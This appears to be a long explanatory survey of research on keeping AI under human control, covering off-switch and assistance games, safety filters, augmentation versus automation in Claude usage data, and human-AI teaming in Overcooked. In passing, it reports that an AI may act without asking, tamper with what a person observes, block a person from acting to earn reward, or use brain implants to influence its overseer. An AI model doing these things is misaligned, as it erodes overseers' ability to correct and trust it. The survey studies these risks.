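In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code is the legacy kind, written for 1.0, or the modern kind, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

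| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The user and the AI then earn 1 on average. This average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best policy, the AI therefore acts without asking the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goal.

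If the AI told her which kind of code it has, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person without loss. Here human-aware explanation helps her keep control, because telling her what she doesn't know removes the AI's reason to bypass her.

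Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a limited channel between the person and the AI makes the AI defer less, and others in which it defers less when the person gets more information or the AI gets less. These games show what is possible and don't predict how typical systems behave, but designers can't assume that making an AI somewhat more transparent will also make it somewhat easier to stop. Garber and colleagues also cite a finding by Emmons and colleagues that an AI in an assistance game can have an incentive to tamper with what the person observes.

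### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the AI has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. Earlier studies used fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an AI assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan for the house. The pair earns a point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly and loses a point for each mistake.

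PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, produced an assistant that hardly helped. The researchers think its early guesses about where to build were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure to choose the assistant's move from those estimates.

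While trying to get PPO to work, the team rewarded an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. The argument therefore depends on the person and the assistant sharing a payoff, which a seemingly harmless change to the scoring can remove.

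Training also required a simulated person. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that assumed people pursue their goal almost optimally predicted real actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of the recorded people.

With one of these simulated people, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house. The simulated person had to place or remove blocks 179 times, compared with 245 when building alone. Another assistant was trained to imitate a human expert, which is similar to an early stage of chatbot training, and it reduced the number only to 241.

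Sixteen real people then built a house five times each, first for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

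That is a modest but useful form of human control. However, the study measured helpfulness, and the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. The designers also gave it the correct scoring rule, so the kind of error Carey describes could not arise.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the task was done. For coding, the score could come from hidden tests, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. This should lead the assistant to ask questions when a request is unclear, and should reduce the reward for merely looking successful. However, like *Mind2Dialogue*, the scheme would depend on simulated users.

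### Blocking outputs that lead to harm

In an assistance game, the AI maximises expected reward, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a small risk of disaster. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose a stricter approach from control engineering, the field that keeps aircraft and other automated systems within safe limits. They separate a person's values, which an AI should promote as far as it can, from the person's critical needs, which it must never violate. They define an AI as safe if it always meets those needs.

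Checking each output by itself can miss harm that comes several steps later. A car that accelerates towards stopped traffic hasn't hit anything yet, but it may soon be unable to stop in time. If a chatbot tells a child to put popcorn in a bowl, the child might then put a metal bowl in the microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore treat the person and the AI as one feedback loop, in which each output affects the person's next action, and that action affects the AI's next output.

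To analyse the loop, engineers need to model several things:

- They need a representation of the current situation, including what the person may believe and intend. For a chatbot, this could be the model's internal encoding of the conversation.
- They need a prediction of how that situation will change after each output and each human response.
- They need a set of responses that the person might plausibly make. It could include everything she is able to do, or leave out, for example, knowingly reckless acts.
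- They need a set of failures, such as injury or financial ruin. These could come from rules set by designers, common sense learned in training, the user's explicit instructions, or needs inferred from her behaviour.

The AI then plays a game against an imaginary adversary who always picks the worst response in the allowed set. Let ℓ measure how far the situation is from failure, with negative values meaning that failure has occurred. The value of a situation is the smallest ℓ that will ever occur if the AI plays as well as possible against this adversary. If this value is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure whatever the person does within the set. Otherwise, it can no longer guarantee that she will avoid harm.

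A safety filter uses this calculation while the AI is running. It has a fallback policy that aims only to avoid failure, and a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI's proposed output. If it would not, a rule replaces the output. Otherwise, the AI continues with its task. In the kitchen example, the monitor would predict that "put it in a bowl" might lead the person to put a metal bowl in the microwave, and the filter would change the instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

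Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the filtered AI will never enter a situation it recognises as a failure if the interaction starts in a situation the monitor classes as safe and the person's responses stay within the allowed set. The theorem assumes an accurate monitor. It covers only failures the AI can recognise, so a chatbot could humiliate a user without detecting it and still satisfy the guarantee.

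Choosing the set of human responses is probably the hardest part. If it includes everything a person could do, almost any recipe counts as dangerous, because a determined user can hurt herself with a kitchen knife. If it is too narrow, someone will do something outside it and the guarantee will no longer hold. Engineers of physical systems have often chosen very pessimistic limits and ended up with overcautious machines. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that generative AI can better predict what people will do in context.

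Their paper is a roadmap, and the evidence that language models could support it is slight. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI explained how to make popcorn, and GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl or plate might not be microwave-safe, but they call this evidence anecdotal. They also expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would still be possible. They warn that someone could use the same long-range predictions of human behaviour to manipulate users.

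A safety filter handles risk differently from the AI in the off-switch game. In the last row of the earlier table, the AI has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 15, and it acts without asking if the person errs more than 1.5% of the time. If that loss were a serious injury, a filter would block the action regardless of the odds, as long as it had a safe alternative. This addresses the worry that a confident AI will risk someone's critical needs, but it does not by itself give that person any power over the AI, because the filter restricts outputs according to needs that designers have specified or the AI has inferred. To protect human control as well, designers would have to include the loss of a working off switch among the failures the filter must prevent.

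## Human augmentation and how it differs from automation

Human augmentation tries to increase a person's abilities, whereas model reconciliation and assistance games change only how an AI treats her. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for her needs, and solve it. He counted faster and better understanding as gains, along with solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble.

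Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system, made up of a person and four "augmentation means":

- Artefacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world, and the symbols she attaches to them.
- Methodology covers the procedures and strategies by which she organises her work.
- Training brings her skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

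Someone from a society without cars or telephones has the same basic faculties as a city driver, but lacks the means to drive through traffic or phone a colleague. Engelbart concluded that intelligence was unlikely to be the limit on people's intellectual effectiveness, and that improving any one of the means would lead to improvements in the others. He proposed starting with computer programmers, because better programming would speed up the next round of research.

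In his best-known example, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the site in perspective, looks up catalogue entries, and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes the design decisions, but the clerk does work that an office would otherwise have paid people to do, so even this example of augmentation includes a good deal of automation.

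### Drawing the line

Engelbart described work as a hierarchy in which every process consists of smaller ones. Making a plan involves writing, writing involves forming letters, and forming letters involves pencil strokes. A machine can automate a small process and thereby augment the person in charge of the larger one. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic's first large study of conversations with its Claude models, similarly notes that automating simple tasks can enhance human capabilities within work that people direct.

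Whether a system augments or automates depends on which task is being considered. A system that automates one task augments a person in a larger task if she can do more than before and still does or directs the larger task. Directing a task means deciding what the work should achieve, judging the result, and being able to change the result.

A calculator automates arithmetic for an engineer designing a bridge and augments her design work, but it replaces a clerk whose whole job was adding columns of figures.

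An aircraft's autopilot automates holding a height and heading. It augments the crew, who choose the route and have more attention left for weather and traffic. If the autopilot instead flew every journey from gate to gate, with a pilot aboard only to switch it off in an emergency, she would have some control over the flight but would no longer be flying the plane or directing it. A person can therefore have some control over an automated system without being augmented by it.

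The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales, so a design can score highly on both. Tong illustrates this with a digital camera, which automates light sensing and image stabilisation while the photographer controls the picture. The distinction is useful because automating a step doesn't always reduce the user's control, but combining the two works best when the user can see the result at a glance, which is much easier with a photograph than with ten thousand lines of code.

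Coding agents are the hardest case for this distinction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took around ten actions for each instruction. By the definition above, most of these users were directing the work.

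A person who only approves a coding agent's proposals may not be augmented. One test is whether the result would change if somebody else did the approving. If an approver accepts every proposal, anyone could replace her, and the agent has automated the programming even though a person approves it. In ordinary sessions, who is in charge does seem to matter. Anthropic found verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions with novices and 28–33% of those with people of intermediate or greater expertise. But Claude rated both the expertise and the success from the same transcripts, so part of the association could come from the rating.

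People can end up supervising AI without choosing to. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Whether people who supervise agents are also directing them depends on how much the monitoring tools show.

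### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has made the best-known argument for preferring augmentation. Its name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues as follows:

- AI that imitates human abilities is a good substitute for human labour.
- Workers whom machines can replace lose economic and political bargaining power, and come to depend on whoever controls the machines.
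- AI that augments people leaves them able to insist on a share of the value. It also creates more value, because it makes new products and services possible.
- Technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate.

He concludes that we should redirect effort towards augmentation. The situation is a trap because people who have lost their bargaining power cannot easily demand a change.

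An invented example shows how bargaining could produce the excessive incentive. A firm and a worker equally split the output her presence adds, and the AI costs nothing.

| | Output with her | Output without her | She gets | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| AI that can nearly replace her | 100 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| AI that only she can put to use | 160 | 20 | 70 | 90 |

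The tool produces 60 more than the substitute, but the firm prefers the substitute because it keeps 95 instead of 90. This answers the objection to Brynjolfsson that profit-seeking firms would already choose augmentation if it created more value. The result depends on the numbers, however. If the tool raised output to 200, the firm would keep 110 and choose augmentation.

Taxes can also encourage automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software, and so gets more automation than is efficient.

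Other economists doubt that imitating human abilities harms workers in general. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can raise the value of another person's skills. Satellite navigation, for example, automated a skill that London taxi drivers spent years learning. Those drivers lost an advantage, but many other people became able to earn money by driving. Agrawal and colleagues would judge AI by its effects on workers, not by whether its designers meant to copy a human skill.

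The taxi case also counts against the third step of Brynjolfsson's argument as he states it. The firm's "output without her" includes what it could produce by hiring somebody else. A tool that makes a beginner as good as an expert augments the beginner but weakens the expert's bargaining position. Augmentation therefore protects bargaining power only for people who remain hard to replace.

A related objection concerns jobs that AI automates only in part. Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its Economic Index, cites Gans and Goldfarb's argument that the remaining tasks in these jobs become bottlenecks. Those tasks become more valuable as the others get cheaper, so workers' income can rise with each advance, at least until AI automates the whole job. The argument therefore offers workers only limited reassurance.

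The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes. When Anthropic removed the tasks that Claude already performs from job descriptions, the travel agent's job lost complex planning but kept ticketing and payments, while the property manager's lost bookkeeping but kept negotiation. Under a framework by the economists Autor and Thompson, travel agents might then see lower wages but more jobs, and property managers higher wages but fewer jobs. However, Anthropic ranked tasks by the education they require, which isn't quite what Autor and Thompson mean by expertise.

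*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, models how large AI's economic effects could be by 2030. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), AI fully automates three-quarters of the work it performs in the middle scenario, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 56.1%. In the extreme scenario, AI fully automates 90% of the work it performs, and labour's share falls to 45.2%. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% below their path without AI, while wages elsewhere end up 33.6% above it. The model assumes that the wages for a fully automated task go to the owners of capital, so it can't confirm the bargaining argument. The researchers stress that the scenarios are not forecasts.

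Early evidence suggests that firms substitute AI for new hires before they replace existing employees. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. All 58 companies use Claude, which Anthropic makes, so they are unusually committed adopters of AI.

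### Scoring people and AI together

Most AI benchmarks test a model on its own, which rewards developers for making people unnecessary. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player working with a computer. They argue that such tests would steer research towards augmentation, measure qualities like helpfulness directly, and allow harder and more realistic tasks. It is a position paper and reports no experimental results.

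*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides some evidence that testing people and models together measures something different from testing models alone. The study used 396 questions from a standard benchmark to compare the accuracy of models alone, people alone, and people who had talked to a model, and collected more than 7,000 conversations between people and two models. A model's accuracy when answering alone poorly predicted the accuracy of people who used it.

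Centaur evaluations have practical drawbacks. They need human participants, and the score depends on who takes part and how much practice they have had. A developer can, by contrast, repeat an ordinary benchmark overnight at little cost.

A joint score also doesn't distinguish augmentation from automation. If a model gets 95% alone and a person using it also gets 95%, the person may have copied every answer. A developer could improve the centaur score by making the model better at doing the whole task, which the proposal was meant to discourage. The evaluation would also have to report the model's score without the person, and give credit only for what the person adds.

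### Rewarding an assistant for widening a person's options

Another approach builds augmentation into the training objective. In information theory, a person's empowerment is a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is

max I(A; S′)

where A is her action, S′ is the resulting state, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action leads reliably to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes.

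If a wheelchair user can reach two rooms of her house, her empowerment is 1 bit. A robot that gives her access to six more rooms raises it to 3 bits, without having to know where she wants to go. If the robot instead carried her to whichever room it thought best, her actions would not affect where she ended up, and her empowerment would be zero even if the robot always chose well.

The assistant never has to infer the person's goal, so it avoids the failures that occur in an assistance game when the list of possible goals is wrong.

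Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). When the next stretch of code is predictable, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the result. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of existing code is, then trains the assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. The method needs no human ratings. In Engelbart's terms, the assistant automates the small processes and leaves the programmer in charge of the larger one.

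A study of 18 people compared this assistant with a strong alternative, and 78% preferred it. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. In a separate test, a simulated programmer solved difficult problems nearly three times as often with it as with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. The human study is small, and code completion suits the method unusually well because the programmer loses very little when the assistant pauses. It is less clear where an agent working overnight should stop.

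Empowerment also counts options regardless of whether they are good. A robot that unlocked the medicine cabinet would increase a confused patient's empowerment as well as her nurse's. Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner put two simulated people in small grid worlds with an assistant that maximised the empowerment of one. The assistant sometimes greatly reduced the other's influence and reward. Maximising their joint empowerment lessened the harm but reduced the reward of the person the assistant had been helping.

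### How people divide work with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers the most detailed public figures on delegation. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorts conversations into five classes. Two count as automation:

- In directive use, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
- In a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and reports back as needed, for example by pasting in error messages.

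Three count as augmentation:

- In learning, the user asks for information or an explanation.
- In task iteration, the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds.
- In validation, the user asks for comments on her own work.

Anthropic gives the following shares for its chat service, Claude.ai. The August totals follow from the changes it reports for November.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use alone |
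|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to iterate and much less likely to delegate whole tasks.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more. Anthropic found in September 2025 that 77% of such uses followed automation patterns. It reported that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, while coding agents' share of the traffic had grown considerably. Claude Code splits one job into many small calls to the model, so it is hard to tell how much people's habits changed.

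The newest edition, from June 2026, rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of giving an overall split (Anthropic, 2026). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The median blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in chat and Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A split based on chat alone will therefore understate how much people delegate as they move from chatbots to agents.

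The split also depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between augmentation and automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) used data from the same index and classified 78.7% of interactions as augmentation, because it counted feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as collaboration. Anthropic's own definition counts them as automation, which brings the automation share of the same data to 53.8%. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each task by whichever share is larger, so one task counts as augmentation with 48.23% augmentation and 47.87% automation.

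A more basic limitation is that the classes cover only the conversation, not the work around it. An engineer who has Claude translate one document for a project she runs counts as automating. A manager who asks Claude to explain a job so that he can stop paying someone to do it counts as learning. So although the index is good evidence of how people interact with Claude, it is weak evidence of whether they still direct their work.

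Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Those who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and autonomy over the next year, which the Turing Trap wouldn't lead us to expect. They may be enthusiasts, and a worker can benefit from delegating to AI before her employer realizes it could do the same. Over half of respondents hoped that in ten years they would have some form of meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts.

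Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* describes a scale that separates AI collaborating with people from AI leading a task from start to finish under supervision. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

### Raising human ability itself

Engelbart thought better tools and methods would greatly increase what people could do without any change to the brain. Some people who worry about AI think that won't be enough and want to raise human ability directly.

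Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly to keep people from being left behind by AI. He argues that people exchange information with computers far too slowly by speaking and typing, and that a fast direct connection would let them achieve a kind of symbiosis with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, favour augmentation for a different purpose. They doubt that today's researchers can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make such an AI pursue what people want, and they would use the time gained by a halt to make some people intelligent enough to try.

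Brain-computer interfaces have made real progress at restoring lost abilities. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues decoded attempted speech from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. She reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation, and about one word in four was wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In January 2024, Neuralink put its first implant, with 1,024 electrodes, into a paralysed man, who used it to move a cursor and play games. Both devices decode movements that a person is trying to make, but they do not improve the person's reasoning.

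A faster connection might not help a healthy person much either. Zheng and Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour, from typing to championship video gaming, conveys only about 10 bits a second. They locate the limit in the brain rather than the fingers. If they are right, most of the capacity of Musk's implant would go unused.

Biological enhancement tries to improve a person's own thinking. The method nearest to practical use is embryo selection, in which parents undergoing IVF use genetic predictions of intelligence to choose an embryo. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might add about 11 IQ points if the predictions became good enough. Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors available in 2019. Editing many genes at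 once could in principle do more, and editing them in adults would bring results sooner. However, intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and nobody has shown how to edit them safely across a living brain.

The most serious objection is that enhancement would take too long. A child conceived in 2027 would be ready for research in about 2050, while Claude's share of leadership in Anthropic's research grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why they want a halt, but the halt would have to last decades unless adult enhancement arrives much sooner than the evidence suggests. Musk cannot give this reply, because his version requires people to keep pace with AI as it develops.

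Access is a problem even if the methods work. The Guardian reported in 2024 that a US start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was charging up to $50,000 to screen 100 embryos for traits including IQ. At that price, the children of the rich would benefit first. This matters a lot if the aim is for people in general to keep their influence, because most would then fall behind enhanced people as well as machines. It might not matter if the only aim were to produce a few hundred exceptional alignment researchers, although nobody could make those children take up the subject, and some might prefer to build more powerful AI.

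Brain interfaces also create a security risk. In 2012 Martinovic and colleagues showed images such as bank cards and digits to people wearing cheap consumer headsets that record brain activity. The researchers could use the signals to narrow down private information such as a PIN, reducing their uncertainty by roughly 15–40% compared with guessing. Those headsets could only read brain activity, but an implant that also stimulated the brain would give an attacker, or an AI system with the wrong goals, a way to influence the person responsible for overseeing the AI.

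## Human-AI teaming and whether an AI can be a teammate

Human-AI teaming divides a task between a person and an AI system, whereas human augmentation aims to increase what one person can do. A team has a shared goal, tasks that depend on each other, and members with distinct roles. A radiologist who measures a nodule with software is using a tool, because the software runs only when she instructs it to. She and the scan-sorting system described earlier could count as a team, because each affects the other's work.

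An AI teammate has to anticipate what its human partner will do, tell her what she cannot see, and hand over work without losing anything. This requires information about her that a tool can work without. In the planning terms used earlier, the teammate needs both P, a model of what she wants and knows, and B, a model of what she expects of it.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, describe three levels of joint work. In coordination, the partners synchronise their timing and resources. In cooperation, they also negotiate when individual and collective goals conflict. In collaboration, they share authority and make joint decisions over long periods. Most experiments on partnering with unfamiliar people test only coordination.

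### Situation awareness and levels of automation

Psychologists explain good human teamwork partly by shared mental models, meaning that team members understand the task, the equipment and each other's roles similarly enough to predict what the others will do. For example, a theatre nurse can have the right instrument ready before the surgeon asks for it. The nurse and surgeon know different things, but their knowledge agrees where their work overlaps. Situation awareness is the shorter-lived part of this knowledge. It covers what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

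The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research needs, draws on decades of work on automation. That work describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more a system does, and the more reliably it does it, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Automation therefore tends to improve results while it works but make failures worse.

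The usual way to describe who does what is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. The version below is condensed from the one in Gao's review.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4) |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
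| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), if asked (8) or if it chooses to (9) |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

Levels 5 and 6 both put a "human in the loop", but an inattentive person stops the work at level 5 and lets it proceed at level 6.

Some researchers object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix the division of labour in advance. The committee cites replies that one system can work at different levels for different functions, and that the levels can change during a task. These replies answer the second objection better than the first, because a level shows how much the machine does but not whether the radiologist's next decision depends on it.

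The part of the task that the AI handles also matters. The committee expects AI to be most useful, and least likely to reduce people's awareness, when it helps them understand a situation. The greatest risk comes from AI that handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. Intermediate levels of automation improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough.

The committee's research needs follow from these findings:

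- **Situation awareness.** Making an AI more transparent helps only once a person is looking at it. Researchers need ways to draw her attention to events the AI cannot handle, and to bring her up to date quickly.
- **Changing levels.** In adaptive automation the system changes the level, and in adaptable automation the person does. The few studies that compare them generally favour adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference, but a busy operator may have no time to make the change. A fighter aircraft's ground-collision system takes over by itself for this reason. It has saved lives, though pilots may become complacent.
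- **Trust.** Out-of-touch operators are partly a problem of trust, and giving people control over the level can raise both trust and awareness.
- **Shared mental models and training.** A person could direct an AI by choosing from a "playbook" of preset behaviours, as a sports team does. The committee wants to know whether playbooks would also help in training and debriefing, and in showing people how a learning system has changed since they last worked with it.
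- **Measurement.** Designers have few methods for analysing in detail how people and AI interact, or for comparing ways of dividing the work in both routine and unexpected conditions.

### Cooking with a stranger

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, to find out whether AI agents could work with someone they had never met, as people often have to. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way in a narrow ring, and in another, neither can reach everything needed to make a soup alone.

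Many successful game-playing programs had learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competition because an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In Carroll's example, a program that would get a payoff of 3 against a perfect opponent gets 7 when a person blunders. But in a cooperative game, a program that chooses its moves as if its partner were perfect gets 1 instead of 8 when a human partner makes a different move.

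The researchers compared self-play agents, agents trained in a small population, and agents trained with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of them to train the model to imitate people. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant.

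That result is weaker than it first appears because the researchers excluded 41 games in which the participant did nothing, stopped early, or mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to test it. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). These games are relevant because people also behave this way with real products.

The self-play agents' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents kept trying to go the same way round and bumped into their human partner until she gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one pot and waited for its soup while she filled the other. Participants learned to work around such habits, so they did much of the adapting.

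### Learning from many partners

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with the human model had helped only because it put the agent in more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that variety matters a great deal.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), agents learned to work with unfamiliar people without training on any recordings of people. The researchers trained 32 partners separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and expert. A new agent then learned to play a cooking game with all of them. In a study of 114 people, it delivered more soups than agents trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred it. The comparison somewhat favors the new agent, because there were only five recorded games per kitchen and the human model had learned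 from half of them.

The agent needed to train with unskilled partners as well as experts. When it trained only with experts, its deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. People in the study often stood still, which an expert partner rarely does.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of unfamiliar situations directly. Its agents still practised only with copies of themselves, but some began each game from a position that a mismatched pair had reached. The table gives average scores. The strangers in it are other AI agents, trained separately in the same way.

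| Kitchen | With a copy | With a stranger | With a stranger, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is an unsuitable test of coordination because most failures with strangers come from unfamiliar positions. This explanation fits the Forced Coordination layout well but Coordination Ring less well. In Coordination Ring, varied starting positions also raised the score with a copy, to 269, and the score with strangers was still 71 points lower. Their broader criticism is sound, because both cooks can see everything and neither has to tell the other anything. OvercookedV2 can hide some information, such as the recipe, from one cook, and existing methods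 struggle when the partners have to work out how to signal as they play.

### The newest results with human partners

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create varied training partners by penalising them for entering particular situations. The partners find unusual but workable ways to do the task, and the main agent learns to cope with them. In one test, four agents had to reach four different destinations, which they could divide up in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained by state blocking scored 982 and 957. In a study of 40 people playing Overcooked, the state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery.

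Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent in varied kitchens as well as with varied partners. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. Seventy-three people each played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored best, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the other five had. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

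The agent had learned something like a simple version of P. The researchers could estimate how skilled its partner was from the agent's internal state, and the estimate loosely matched people's reported experience of the game. With a skilled simulated partner, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to finish filling it. With a weak one, it completed another pot itself so at least one soup would cook.

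Neither of these studies tested the other's method, so it is unclear which is better. The earlier *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reported that people scored higher with an AI agent than with an expert human partner, but it had only 25 participants and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

An agent can also score highly with cooperative partners despite a lack of understanding. *PopGen* (2026) paired a self-play agent with a simulated cook that filled the pots but never started them. The agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started a pot, and it served no soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method added onions anyway, making soup worth nothing. Varied practice had taught it to handle partners with different skills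 and habits but not different goals, which assistance games address.

The experiments are also short and small. Strouse's and Kang's games lasted a minute. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games to leave more time for adaptation, but a hospital team works together for months. Almost every study pairs one person with one agent. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), Sheng and Paleja ran what they believe is the first Overcooked study with two people and one agent, with 30 participants. A second person makes the agent's job harder because it must also avoid disrupting how the two people already work together.

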